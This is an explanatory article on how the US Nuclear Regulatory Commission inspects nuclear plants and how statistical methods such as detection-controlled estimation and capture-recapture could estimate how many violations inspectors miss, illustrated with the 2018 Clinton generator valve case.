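# Do NRC inspections make nuclear plants safer? The empirical evidence

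## How the NRC inspects plants and what it records

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent federal agency that licenses commercial nuclear power plants and checks that the companies running them follow its rules. It stations inspectors at every operating plant, sends specialists on scheduled visits and assembles teams after unusual events. It is hard to measure whether these inspections make accidents less likely, because serious accidents are too rare to provide useful statistics. The agency's records of violations are also hard to interpret because they include only those that someone noticed and wrote up, so a plant with few recorded violations may be well run or may have inspectors who are missing problems.

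### The inspectors and their sample

Resident inspectors work full time at a single plant site. The agency has posted them since 1977, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*. They live nearby, keep an office at the plant and come in on nights, weekends and holidays as needed. Every operating plant has at least two. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the agency's executive director, King (2026), took that number as fixed while proposing other changes. Specialists in areas such as security, radiation protection, emergency planning and fire protection come from four regional offices and make 10 to 25 routine inspections a year at each plant.

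Most of this work is baseline inspection, the minimum that every plant receives regardless of its record. King put the baseline at about 2,165 hours of direct inspection per site per year when the present system began in April 2000, and at 2,012 hours for a two-reactor site before the cuts that the commissioners approved in March 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted inspections of all kinds. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) reported that they took 411,490 hours in fiscal year 2005, or 77 hours a week for each reactor, and that the baseline accounted for 73 percent of that time.

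Inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a plant that runs around the clock. When GAO reviewed the baseline inspection program, it consisted of more than 30 written procedures, some due every quarter and some every three years, each with a range of samples to complete. (For fire protection, the range was 16 to 24 before the 2026 changes.) Inspectors choose the samples based on the risk attached to the equipment, the time since it was last inspected, and possible problems suggested by the plant's own reports, allegations or conversations with staff. Because inspectors look where they expect problems, the share of samples that turn up a problem does not directly measure a plant's overall rate of violations.

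The NRC also carries out inspections in response to problems. Supplemental inspections follow poor results and have three levels. At the lowest level, inspectors check that the plant found the cause of a problem and fixed it. At the highest, a multidisciplinary team can spend months on the inspection, which includes considering whether the plant may keep operating. Special inspections follow a particular event. Plants also send the NRC a set of performance indicators every three months, including the number of unplanned scrams, which are rapid and often automatic reactor shutdowns.

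### One event, from valve to finding

In May 2018 the Clinton Power Station in Illinois, then run by Exelon, was shut down for refuelling. The reactor still needed cooling, and if the outside grid failed, emergency diesel generators would have to supply the power. Compressed air starts these generators, and during maintenance workers had shut two valves on the Division 2 generator's air line. When the maintenance ended on 9 May, their instructions called for a full restoration by written procedure. A senior operator put it off because the generator's cooling water was still out of service, and left a note in the control-room log. The next day a second senior operator ordered only part of the procedure, to put back some fuses. A third mistook the partly completed procedure for a completed one and declared the generator available early on 11 May.

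On 14 May the plant took its Division 1 generator out of service for planned work. A second generator could not have started because its valves were closed, so the plant had neither for three and a half days. An operator on a routine round then noticed the closed valves, and the second generator was available again 42 minutes later. The NRC (2018) reported this after a special inspection in late June by an engineer, a health physicist and a senior resident inspector borrowed from another plant.

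If an inspector notices something that might matter to safety, it becomes an "issue of concern". Under NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), the issue is a performance deficiency if the company failed to meet a requirement or a standard it had set itself, and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the failure. At Clinton, the deficiency was the failure to follow the procedures that would have opened the closed valves, not the closed valves themselves. The inspectors grouped several such lapses into one deficiency.

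NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026) defines a violation, which is slightly different from a deficiency, as a failure to comply with a legally binding requirement. If a company falls short of its own voluntary standard, that is a deficiency but not a violation. A company can also commit a violation without having a deficiency, if it breaks a rule in a way it could not have foreseen.

Inspectors then decide whether the deficiency is more than minor. If it is, it becomes a finding and goes into a public inspection report, unless security rules prevent publication. The plant must still correct a minor violation, but inspectors do not routinely document it, so researchers have little record of it. The Clinton deficiency was more than minor because it had left a safety system wrongly lined up and unavailable when the plant was relying on it. The NRC has since rewritten the test. According to a law firm's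 summary, Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a deficiency at a running plant now counts as minor if the safety equipment could still do its job without repairs or other compensating measures. A valve left in the wrong position might therefore produce no finding if it did not disable anything.

The NRC then gives the finding a colour. For reactor equipment, the colour usually depends on the increase in core damage frequency, which is the yearly chance of core damage with the deficiency minus the plant's normal yearly chance. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) assigns Green to increases of up to one in a million, White up to one in 100,000, Yellow up to one in 10,000, and Red to anything larger. Simple screening questions can be enough to rate a finding Green. Any finding that might be worse goes to risk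 analysts and a review panel, with a goal of 255 days from identification to final colour.

The Clinton finding needed the longer evaluation. In October 2018 a second report by the NRC (2018) gave a best estimate of 3.8 in a million for the chance of core damage, which made the finding a preliminary White. The analysts assumed that a plant in this state loses grid power 0.17 times a year, so the chance of a loss within three and a half days was about 1 in 600. Their estimate implies that roughly one such loss in 400 would have led to core damage, because the crew had other ways to restore power or cool the core. They could reopen the valves, connect portable equipment or draw power from a smaller third generator.

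That last fraction depends on guesses about how people perform under stress. The analysts gave the crew a 20 percent chance of failing to recover the Division 2 generator within the hour available. When they substituted 88 percent, derived from statistics on past failures, the result was Yellow. With Exelon's figure of 0.5 percent, it was Green. Exelon contested the preliminary White in a December filing, which the NRC (2019) released the next month. The attachments included 447 pages on how long the batteries would last and 467 pages of training material. Years earlier, industry officials had told GAO that companies contest White findings because most findings are Green, so a single White can put a plant in the bottom quarter of the industry.

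The plant began correcting the problem before the NRC assigned the finding a colour. It reopened the valves, retrained its operators, changed how it tracked unfinished procedures, and had operators start logging the air pressure downstream of the valves. The inspectors checked several of these changes themselves. Most findings get less attention from the NRC. About 97 percent of the more than 4,000 findings from 2001 to 2005 were Green, and for those the NRC relies on the plant's own corrective action programme, which inspectors review periodically.

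A final White finding can lead to more oversight as well as a repair. The NRC sets each plant's level of oversight by assigning the plant to a column of an "action matrix". Under the criteria GAO described, one White finding triggered the lightest supplemental inspection, but the NRC revised those criteria in May 2026. The NRC issues most fines through a separate process called traditional enforcement, which covers wilful violations, violations with actual safety consequences and violations that obstruct the NRC's work. It normally treats a violation tied to a Green finding as "non-cited" and issues no formal notice.

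The number of findings can differ from the number of mishaps or mistakes. In this case, the special inspection recorded three findings from one mishap, and the main finding alone covered half a dozen skipped steps. The other two findings were Green. One was issued because staff had not noticed the closed valves sooner, and the other because the checklist for operators' rounds lacked adequate limits for judging the generator's readings.

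### Who found it

The NRC sorts findings by how they were discovered. An *NRC-identified* finding is one that inspectors found and that the plant did not know about or had not documented in its corrective action programme. A *licensee-identified* finding is one that the company holding the plant's licence found by deliberately checking. A *self-revealed* finding ("self-revealing" in older documents) becomes apparent through an equipment failure, an unplanned shutdown, an alarm or a flooded floor.

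These labels are an imprecise measure of how much inspectors catch, because the lines between them are not sharp. The NRC classed all three Clinton findings as self-revealed, although a plant operator found the valves on a routine round and the current definitions give operator rounds as an example of licensee identification. The NRC-identified label also covers problems that the plant found first but, in the inspector's view, evaluated badly. Findings with this label don't always come from routine inspections. In 2024, a special inspection at another plant led the NRC to record as NRC-identified that staff had not traced the defective part that made a generator fail a test.

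A finding from Clinton a year after the valve episode is a clearer example of what inspectors can add. In 2019, NRC inspectors noticed that the plant lacked procedures to ensure that a cooling system would perform properly in a total loss of AC power. They found the gap without a breakdown to expose it, and it might otherwise have gone unnoticed until the plant needed those procedures. They recorded it as a Green finding with no violation.

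### Records from before 2000

Some of the studies use data from the 1980s and 1990s, when the NRC graded violations and plants differently. It assigned violations a severity level, with Level I the most serious, on a scale it now uses only in traditional enforcement. Every 12 to 24 months it also gave each plant an overall rating, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, and senior managers met to draw up a "watch list" of plants that needed more attention. GAO found that the agency applied the ratings inconsistently, partly because it lacked specific criteria and relied on subjective judgement.

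The Reactor Oversight Process replaced the ratings in April 2000. The basic unit of record became the performance deficiency instead of the violation. The NRC began grading findings by estimated risk instead of severity, and it based its overall verdict on rules for combining colours and indicators instead of managers' judgement. A change in the numbers across that date may therefore result from the new way of recording and grading. Data from the early years of the new system also need care, because the NRC abolished a category of "no color" findings in 2002.

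### What the evidence has to show

Inspections can make plants safer in two ways. Inspectors can detect violations and get plants to fix both the faulty equipment, such as a valve, and the underlying cause. Inspections can also deter violations, because plants expect inspectors to look and penalties to follow. Both depend on fewer violations meaning a lower risk of an accident. Inspections could deter violations even if inspectors detect very few, and detecting many doesn't guarantee that plants will change anything.

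In the Clinton case, the records cover some parts of this chain better than others. They show that an operator, not an inspector, found the valves. They document the correction well and give an uncertain estimate of the added risk. They contain no evidence of deterrence, because a violation that a plant avoided leaves no report.

| Kind of data | Link it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NRC-identified findings and inspection hours | Inspection detects violations | The count mixes how many violations exist with how many inspectors catch |
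| Self-revealed and licensee-identified findings | The same link, through what inspectors did not find first | Many missed violations never come to light |
| Follow-up inspections and repeat findings | Detection leads to correction | Follow-up of Green findings is patchy |
| A plant's record before and after a change in inspection or penalties | Deterrence, usually mixed with correction | Poor performance itself brings more inspection |
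| Risk calculations behind the colours | Fewer violations lower accident risk | Results can swing with assumptions about human error |
| Scrams and accident sequence precursors (events or faults that, by the NRC's calculation, raised the chance of core damage above a set level) | The end of the chain | Better equipment or maintenance can produce the same trend |

The inspection system's design creates the weakness in the fourth row, reverse causation. A White finding triggers a supplemental inspection, so troubled plants receive more inspection hours. Anyone who simply compared heavily and lightly inspected plants could wrongly conclude that inspectors cause problems.

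## How to separate violations from the chance of detecting them

Statistical methods can separate a plant's true violation rate from the chance that inspectors find and report each violation, but counts of reported violations aren't enough. The methods also need other data or an assumption, such as results from a second inspection of the same equipment or an assumption about how detection improves with effort. The estimates can only be as reliable as that added data or assumption.

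### Why recorded counts can rank plants wrongly

Suppose violations occur at a plant independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The number in a given year then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Suppose also that inspectors find and report each violation with probability p, independently of the others. The number they record in a year then also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean λp.

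To see why, consider the ways in which inspectors could record exactly d violations. Some number v, at least as large as d, must have arisen, and the inspectors must have found d of them and missed the rest. Adding up the probabilities over every possible v gives

P(d recorded) = Σ [e^(−λ) λ^v / v!] × [v! / (d! (v − d)!)] p^d (1 − p)^(v − d) = e^(−λp) (λp)^d / d!

Cohen showed in *Gains, Claims and Pains* (2007), a thesis on workplace safety regulation, that the final expression is the ordinary Poisson formula with λp in place of λ. The two unknowns, λ and p, appear only as a product.

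Suppose Plant A has 10 violations a year and its inspectors find 30 percent of them, while Plant B has 5 a year and its inspectors find 80 percent. Inspectors record an average of 3 violations a year at A and 4 at B, so B looks worse even though A has twice as many. They miss an average of 7 a year at A and 1 at B, a larger gap than the one in total violations.

Collecting more years of records would not separate violations from the chance of detecting them. It would make the estimate of plant A's average, 3 recorded violations a year, more precise, but that average could come from 10 violations with a 0.3 chance of detecting each, 4 with a 0.75 chance, or 30 with a 0.1 chance. The variation from year to year would not help either, because all three combinations produce the same Poisson distribution of recorded violations.

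Real counts usually vary more than this simple model predicts. Cohen analysed 1,963 planned inspections of paper-industry workplaces by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Inspectors cited an average of 2.75 serious violations per inspection, with a variance of about 15, whereas a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. The usual remedy is to let the underlying rate vary randomly between workplaces, which gives a negative binomial distribution. Its mean is still λp, so the ranking problem remains.

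In NRC data, p depends on what inspectors record as well as what they notice, because minor violations rarely enter the record. If the agency raises the threshold for a more-than-minor violation, p falls even if inspectors notice as much as before.

### Feinstein's two equations

In the late 1980s, the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a general approach to this problem called detection-controlled estimation (Feinstein 1990, *Detection Controlled Estimation*). It fits two linked equations, one for whether violations occur and one for whether inspectors detect them, while an ordinary analysis fits a single equation to the recorded violations.

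The simplest version is binary: each inspection either records a violation or does not. It works as follows.

1. The violation equation gives the probability F that a violation is present. F depends on features of the plant, such as its age or design, each multiplied by an unknown weight. A fixed curve converts the weighted total into a probability between 0 and 1.
2. The detection equation gives the probability G that the inspection finds a violation that is present. G depends in the same way on features of the inspection, such as who carried it out and how long it took.
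3. The two equations together give the probability of each possible record. Inspectors record a violation only if one is present and they find it, which has probability F × G. They record nothing if there was no violation or if they missed one. The probability of that is (1 − F) + F(1 − G), or 1 − FG.
4. The researcher multiplies these probabilities across all the inspections in the data. The result is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the whole set of records for a given choice of weights. A computer then searches for the weights that make it as large as possible.

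Suppose the probability of a violation (F) is 0.6 and the probability that inspectors detect it (G) is 0.5. Out of 100 inspections, inspectors would record a violation in 30. In the other 70, the plant complied in 40 and the inspectors missed a violation in 30, so a plant with a clean report still has a 43 percent chance of a hidden violation. An analyst who took the records at face value would count all 70 as compliant.

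Step 3 has no term for false detections, so it assumes that inspectors never record a violation that didn't happen. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein 1991) makes the same assumption about tax examiners. Feinstein wrote that this matched the accepted view at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) but should be tested. It should also be tested at nuclear plants, where companies sometimes dispute what inspectors report. If some recorded violations are mistaken, the method will overestimate how often plants commit violations or how often inspectors detect them.

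The count version of the method allows for NRC inspections that find several violations. Its violation equation gives the average number of violations, λ, instead of a probability. Each violation has the same chance G of being found, so the recorded number has mean λG, and the likelihood for an inspection that records d violations is e^(−λG) (λG)^d / d!. A plant with an average of 4 violations per inspection and a detection probability of 0.5 would have a clean report about 14 percent of the time, but it would have no violations only about 2 percent of the time.

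The tax study uses a third version of the model because an examiner may find only part of the income someone has hidden. In this version, the detection equation gives the fraction of hidden income the examiner finds, from none to all of it.

### What rotating inspectors can reveal

Even with one equation for violations and another for detection, it may not be possible to separate the two using the data. Economists call this the problem of identification. A model is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would be consistent with only one answer.

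Return to plants A and B, and let their inspectors trade places from time to time. Inspector 1 finds 30 percent of violations wherever they work, and Inspector 2 finds 80 percent. The average yearly records are then:

| | Inspector 1 (p = 0.3) | Inspector 2 (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A (λ = 10) | 3 | 8 |
| Plant B (λ = 5) | 1.5 | 4 |

Because the inspectors rotated, an analyst who sees only the four averages can correct the false ranking by comparing the plants under the same inspector. Plant A has twice as many recorded violations as plant B under each inspector, so its true rate must be twice as high. At each plant, Inspector 2 finds about 2.7 times as many violations as Inspector 1.

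But the analyst still doesn't know how many violations there are. Suppose plant A had 20 a year and plant B had 10, while inspector 1 found only 15 percent of them and inspector 2 found 40 percent. The four averages would not change. Multiplying every λ by a constant c and dividing every p by c leaves the products unchanged, since cλ × p/c = λp. The only limit on c is that no inspector can find more than 100 percent of violations. From inspector 2's records, the analyst can therefore infer that plant A has at least 8 a year and plant B at least 4, but can't infer an upper limit.

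The NRC could use the ratios alone to decide which plants deserve more attention or which inspectors need training. But the ratios can't show how many violations inspectors miss, or how many more they would find with twice the hours.

Even the ratios depend on Inspector 2's advantage being the same at both plants. If it is, 8/3 and 4/1.5 in the table should agree. They would differ if, say, Inspector 2 knew plant A's type of reactor especially well. The plants must also behave the same way whoever is inspecting. If plant A took more care when it expected the stricter inspector, its true violation rate would fall during those visits, and the comparison would understate that inspector's skill. Finally, inspectors must visit more than one plant to be compared this way, so regional specialists who visit many plants are more useful than residents who stay at one for years.

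### What can fix the level

One way to find the missing constant is to use the shape of the detection curve. The probability of detection cannot exceed 1, so extra inspection effort must eventually raise it by less. How quickly these gains shrink suggests how close inspectors already are to finding every violation.

Suppose the NRC tried three equally spaced levels of effort at similar plants and recorded averages of 2.7, 5.0 and 7.3 violations. The detection equation is often an S-shaped logistic curve, on which each equal step in effort adds the same amount to the log-odds of detection, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If λ is 10, the three detection probabilities are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and each step adds 1.0 to the log-odds. If λ is 20, the probabilities are 0.13, 0.25 and 0.37, and the steps add 0.76 and 0.55. Only λ = 10 gives equal steps, so an analyst who trusts the logistic curve can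 conclude that λ is 10.

That answer depends on the curve as well as the data. Inspectors might do their most productive checks first, so that the second increase in effort achieves less than the first. In that case, 20 could be the right number, even with the same records.

Cohen worked out when this approach can succeed. As a rule of thumb, the analyst needs a variable that affects detection but not violations, and it should have at least three distinct values. Two plants and two inspectors are therefore too few, whatever the curve. Some curves fail however much data there is. If both equations are exponential, or both are straight lines, the analyst can move a constant from one to the other without changing any prediction. Feinstein had argued that the exponential was the only standard form that failed, but Cohen found counterexamples and showed that Feinstein's theorem needed tighter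 conditions.

If both equations use the same variables and the same functional form, the analyst can swap them and get identical predictions. They therefore can't tell from the data which equation describes violations and which describes detection.

These difficulties also arise outside inspections. Econometricians use the term "partial observability" for models where the data show only whether two things both happened, and they call the count version an "under-reported count model". In both, the ratios are usually much easier to estimate than the level.

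Cohen's own analysis of the OSHA inspections relied heavily on one variable, the length of the case, to separate violations from detection. It was the only variable that appeared in the detection equation alone. Cohen put industry, union membership and most other features of an inspection in both equations because they could plausibly affect both violations and detection. The final version of the model estimated an average of 6.0 serious violations per inspection and an average detection probability of 51 percent.

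Case length is a doubtful choice for a variable that is supposed to affect only detection. A case may last longer because the inspector has already found many violations, and the recorded length includes administrative time and any appeals. Cohen acknowledged these problems but could not simply remove the variable, because the model could not be identified without it. A revised version treated case length as a sign of how suspicious the inspector was on arrival. The revision also changed other results. Partial inspections appeared worse than complete ones at detecting violations in the original model and better in the revised one, although neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The 51 percent figure is best read as what the data imply if case length affects only detection.

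The NRC has better candidates for a variable that affects detection but not violations, such as the identity of the inspector, provided that managers do not send their best inspectors to the worst plants. Repeated inspections can also help. If a violation that inspectors miss is still there at the next inspection, later records contain information about earlier misses. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, included this persistence in a model of more than a thousand NRC inspections.

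### A test against tax audits

Tax evasion is one of the few areas where detection-controlled estimates can be compared with an independent figure. Feinstein used 2,267 audited returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985, and estimated a separate detection rate for each examiner who had handled at least 15 cases. On average, examiners found about half of all unreported income, so each dollar they detected implied about $1.95 in total.

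The IRS had taken a different approach in 1976, when it had a set of returns audited in the normal way and then sent some of them to other examiners with extra records about the taxpayers. The second group found a considerable amount that the first had missed. From this and some smaller studies, the IRS estimated that people who filed returns underpaid their 1982 taxes by $46.2 billion. Feinstein's estimate was $47 billion, plus or minus $7.8 billion at 90 percent confidence. The close agreement is good evidence that Feinstein's method can get the overall level about right.

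Less reassuringly, the model suggested that overstated deductions were slightly harder to detect than hidden income, although they should be easier because they leave a paper trail. The estimated level of detection was also sensitive to the examiners who appeared to be the best, because the method in effect assigns the highest detection rates to the examiners with the strongest results and measures everyone else against them. The estimated rate for these top examiners ranged from about 75 percent to over 90 percent, depending on the version of the model.

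Feinstein's basic model assumed that the chance factors behind evasion were unrelated to those behind detection. That would be wrong if examiners looked harder when they noticed something odd about a taxpayer. When Feinstein allowed the two to be related, the estimated correlation was 0.8, which is very strong, and the differences between examiners shrank. In the basic model, senior examiners had seemed to detect 37 percent of evasion on the 1982 returns, against 50 percent for their junior colleagues, but with the correlation included, the senior examiners seemed better.

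It's not clear which version to believe. The more flexible model includes the basic one as a special case, so it should fit the same returns at least as well, but the published figures show a worse fit. The computer search may have missed the best fit. Either way, a researcher who used only the basic model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about senior staff.

NRC data have the same weakness, because inspectors look hardest where they expect problems. A model that doesn't account for this may overestimate an inspector's skill when a tip led to the finding, or make a plant look worse than it is because inspectors examined it more closely.

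Unusually thorough inspections could provide a firmer basis for separating violations from the chance of detecting them. In the conference talk *Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data*, Feinstein (2004) described an IRS sample of this kind. It covered about 1,100 of the nearly 50,000 taxpayers in a larger study, and all 1,100 were to be audited. Feinstein warned that even this sample might give too few cases per examiner to estimate the detection equation. The NRC regulates far fewer plants than the IRS has taxpayers, so a similar programme would have to inspect each plant many times.

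### Inspecting the same thing twice

A more direct method is to have two inspectors examine the same equipment separately and compare the violations they find. Ecologists developed this technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many in a second catch are marked. If a large share are marked, the first catch included much of the population.

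Suppose the first inspector finds 20 violations, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first inspector found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If the first inspector also found two thirds of all violations, the total is 30, since 20 is two thirds of 30. The two lists contain 25 different violations (20 + 15 − 10), so neither inspector found the other 5.

| | Second inspector found it | Second inspector missed it |
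|---|---|---|
| First inspector found it | 10 | 10 |
| First inspector missed it | 5 | 5 (estimated) |

The general formula, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap, which here gives 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The estimate can be biased when the numbers are small, and a standard correction by Douglas Chapman reduces it to 29.5. Chance affects the estimate more than this bias does. An overlap of 12 would have given 25 violations with 2 missed, while an overlap of 8 would have given about 37 with 10 missed. The NRC would therefore need to combine many double inspections to get a useful figure.

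The calculation also assumes that the inspectors work independently and that all violations are equally easy to find. The second assumption is rarely true, and when it fails the estimate is usually too low. Suppose there are really 60 violations, of which 20 are easy to find and 40 are hard:

| | Number | First inspector finds | Second inspector finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 12 | 9.6 |
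| Hard | 40 | 4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 15 | 9.9 |

The two inspectors produce almost the same lists as before, so the formula again gives about 30 violations, half the true number. It implies that they missed only 5, but they missed 35. The error arises because most of the violations the second inspector finds are easy to spot. The first inspector finds about two thirds of the violations on the second's list but only one third of all 60. Because both inspectors concentrate on the same visible problems, their lists overlap heavily, and the formula overestimates the share of violations they found.

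The analyst cannot tell from two inspectors' lists alone whether some violations were harder to find than others. The lists provide only three numbers: violations that both inspectors found, those that only the first found and those that only the second found. Estimating the total number of violations and the two detection rates uses all three. A third independent inspector would make some checks possible.

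Software engineers have studied the technique closely because they use inspections to decide whether code needs another review. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections under 48 sets of conditions, varying the inspectors' ability and the number and difficulty of hard defects. They compared six estimators, including some designed for defects of unequal difficulty. Chapman's estimator led to the best decisions about whether to inspect again, although it treats all defects as equally hard to find. A more realistic model is not necessarily better when there are only two lists to fit it to.

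At a nuclear plant, how the inspections were arranged would matter as much as the formula. Resident inspectors at the same site usually share information, which makes their lists overlap more and the estimate too low. If two inspectors divided the work, one concentrating on electrical equipment and the other on fire protection, their lists would overlap too little and the estimate would be too high. The plant would also have to leave violations uncorrected until both inspectors had finished, which would be unacceptable for dangerous ones.

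If the plant must fix problems immediately, analysts can estimate the total number of violations from how quickly new discoveries decline. Suppose one inspection finds 20 violations, the plant corrects them, and a second inspection with the same effort finds 10 more. The drop by half suggests that the first inspection found half of the violations, so there were 40 at the start and 10 remain after the second inspection. *A removal model for estimating detection probabilities from point-count surveys* (Farnsworth, Pollock and colleagues, 2000) adapted this idea to songbird counts by dividing each count into several time intervals. The method tends to underestimate the total when some violations are harder to find than others, because inspectors find the easy ones first and the yield then drops quickly.

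### Planting faults

The most reliable way to measure detection is to inspect something whose true number of faults is already known. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* uses results from 16 inspections of software specifications in which experimenters had planted every defect. Professionals from a NASA software laboratory carried out the inspections in groups of six to eight.

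In one of these inspections, six people reviewed a 17-page specification for a cash machine that contained 30 defects. Individually they found between 6 and 13, and together they found 23. The usual capture-recapture calculation, extended to six inspectors, gives an estimated total of about 25. Managers relying on that estimate would have concluded that about 2 defects remained, when there were 7. This is only one inspection, but Padberg noted that several earlier studies had also found that such estimates tended to be too low and that their errors varied widely from one inspection to the next.

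Padberg instead used past inspections for which the true number of defects was known, at least approximately, because the defects they missed came to light later. The method's estimates had an average error of 6.6 percent on half of the data. Padberg discarded the estimates for the other half because the method flagged them as unreliable. The NRC could try something similar by tracing violations discovered late back to the inspections that missed them, though this would leave out violations that are never discovered.

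Testing inspectors by planting physical faults at a working nuclear plant, such as disabling an emergency generator, would be dangerous. The NRC could instead insert errors into copies of procedures, calculations or maintenance records and ask inspectors to review them. This would give a true detection rate for errors in documents, but inspectors might be much better or worse at spotting physical faults, such as a closed valve on an air line.

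## How many violations NRC inspections miss

No reliable figure exists for the share of violations that NRC inspectors miss today. The agency does not deliberately introduce faults at working plants or routinely send separate teams to inspect the same equipment, which would be the most direct ways to measure detection. The main evidence is a statistical study from the 1980s, investigations of defects that inspections missed for years, and a rough extrapolation by an advocacy group. Inspectors have missed serious problems, including the deep corrosion of the reactor lid that workers discovered at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002.

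### Feinstein's study of reactor inspections

In a 1989 study, Feinstein applied the binary and count versions of detection-controlled estimation to NRC inspections, allowing for persistence. Feinstein used these models to look for factors associated with more violations, rank plants by their tendency to commit them, and measure how much detection rates varied among inspectors. Feinstein also examined whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences, which are events that the NRC judges significant for public health or safety and reports to Congress. The abstract gives no results for these questions, and the full paper is available only to subscribers.

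Any detection rates from the study would describe an earlier inspection system. GAO reported that NRC inspections found 12,170 safety violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, or about 2,000 a year. That is more than twice the number of findings per year in the early 2000s, when the NRC counted different things.

The link between missed violations and abnormal occurrences matters most for safety, because it bears on whether missed violations are dangerous, but it is also the hardest to establish. In the basic Poisson model, where λ is the average number of violations per inspection and p is the probability of detecting each one, the number of missed violations follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ(1 − p) and does not depend on how many the inspectors found. If a plant averages 4 violations per inspection and inspectors detect half, the best estimate is 2 missed violations whether they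 reported none or five.

The estimate therefore comes from the characteristics of the plant and the inspection, which may affect accidents in other ways. Suppose older plants have more violations and more worn-out equipment. They would then have both a higher estimate of missed violations and more abnormal occurrences, even if the missed violations caused none of those occurrences.

### How missed violations build up

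Persistence changes what a count of findings means. Suppose 2 new violations arise at a plant between inspections, and inspectors find each violation that is present with probability 0.5. Suppose also that violations end only when inspectors find them, at which point the plant fixes them. If N violations are present before one inspection, the number before the next is

N(next) = (1 − p) × N + λ

where λ is the number of new violations per period. N stops changing when inspectors remove as many violations as arise between visits. That happens when pN = λ, so N = λ/p, which here is 2/0.5 = 4. Inspectors find 2 and leave 2, and 2 new ones bring the total back to 4.

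Now suppose that p falls to 0.3, perhaps because inspectors have less time. The averages change as follows:

| Inspection | Present beforehand | Found | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First after it | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Second | 4.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Third | 5.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 5.8 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Long run | 6.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

Findings drop by 40 percent and then recover, reaching 1.9 at the seventh inspection, because inspectors are finding a smaller share of a growing number of violations. Someone who compared findings from before the change with those from several inspections later might conclude that the change had done no harm, although the number of violations left at the plant had more than doubled. The same could happen after the NRC's 2026 cut in inspection, if the cut lowers detection.

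In the long run, this model produces an average of λ findings per inspection, whatever the value of p. The simpler model without persistence produces an average of λp, because each missed violation disappears before the next visit. With persistence, violations last longer when p is lower. It takes an average of two inspections to find a violation when p is 0.5, and between three and four when p is 0.3.

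Persistence can also help researchers estimate the detection rate. Suppose a sharper inspector takes over at the plant in the last row of the table, raising p from 0.3 back to 0.5. The next three inspections find 3.3, 2.7 and 2.3 violations as the backlog clears. The excess over the long-run average of 2 halves each time, which shows that the new inspector finds half of the violations present. Without persistence, comparing inspectors would reveal only the ratio between their detection rates.

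This calculation assumes that violations end only when inspectors find them, but plants also find problems themselves. If the plant fixed half of the leftover violations before each new inspection, the drop in p from 0.5 to 0.3 would permanently lower findings from 1.3 to 0.9. After a sharper inspector arrived, the excess findings would shrink by three quarters at each visit. An analyst who ignored the plant's own repairs would then estimate the inspector's detection rate at 75 percent when it was 50 percent.

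The assumption is poor for something like the closed valves at Clinton, which an operator noticed within days, but better for a mistake in a design calculation, which no one may have reason to check for decades.

Violations that are hard to spot also accumulate more than others. Suppose one in ten violations is hard to spot, and inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding it at each visit, compared with 60 percent for the rest. With the same 2 new violations per period, each inspection would eventually leave about 1.2 easy violations and 3.8 hard ones undetected. The hard ones would make up about three quarters of those missed, and each would last an average of 20 inspections.

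### Defects that lasted for years

NRC records contain many defects of this long-lasting kind. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017) reviewed nearly 60 inspection reports that mentioned "latent" issues or conditions, meaning faults that stay hidden until something exposes them. The group is an advocacy organization that has long pressed the NRC to enforce its rules more strictly, and it was arguing against an industry proposal to replace some NRC inspections with the plants' own assessments. The table lists some of its cases and one from the Robinson plant in South Carolina that the group described elsewhere.

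| Plant | Defect | Began | Came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | Electrical cable without the outer jacket that the design required | 1986 | 2010 | It caught fire |
| Columbia | Higher control-room temperature limit, adopted without NRC approval | 1989 | 2013 | NRC inspectors |
| Grand Gulf | Inadequate safety evaluation of a change to spent-fuel storage | 2001 | 2012 | NRC finding |
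| Columbia | Altered pump operation that made a backup cooling system trip | 2001 | 2005 | The system failed when operators needed it |
| Kewaunee | Emergency procedure missing a step to close two steam valves | 2006 | 2010 | NRC finding |
| Nine Mile Point | Procedure that left valves unable to close in some accidents | 2009 | 2012 | Plant workers |

The defects that inspectors found are successes for the inspection programme, but they are also evidence that earlier inspections missed them. The Grand Gulf evaluation was in the plant's files for 11 years before the NRC recorded the problem. Specialists normally review a sample of such evaluations every three years, so they probably did several reviews in that time. They may not have picked this evaluation, or may have read and accepted it.

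The detection rate is the chance that inspectors examine an item multiplied by the chance that they recognise the problem when they do. If inspectors sample a quarter of a plant's evaluations and recognise 80 percent of the bad ones they read, they detect 20 percent of all the bad ones. More inspection hours would mainly increase the share of items examined, while better training would increase the share of problems recognised.

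The same document from the Union of Concerned Scientists compared the violations inspectors found with the reports plants filed. NRC rule 50.59 lets plants change equipment or procedures without the agency's approval if the change stays within limits the agency has already accepted. From 2001 to 2012, the NRC recorded 138 findings that plants had broken this rule. A search found only 10 formal event reports from plants that mentioned the rule in the same period, and inspectors had prompted some of the reports the group reviewed.

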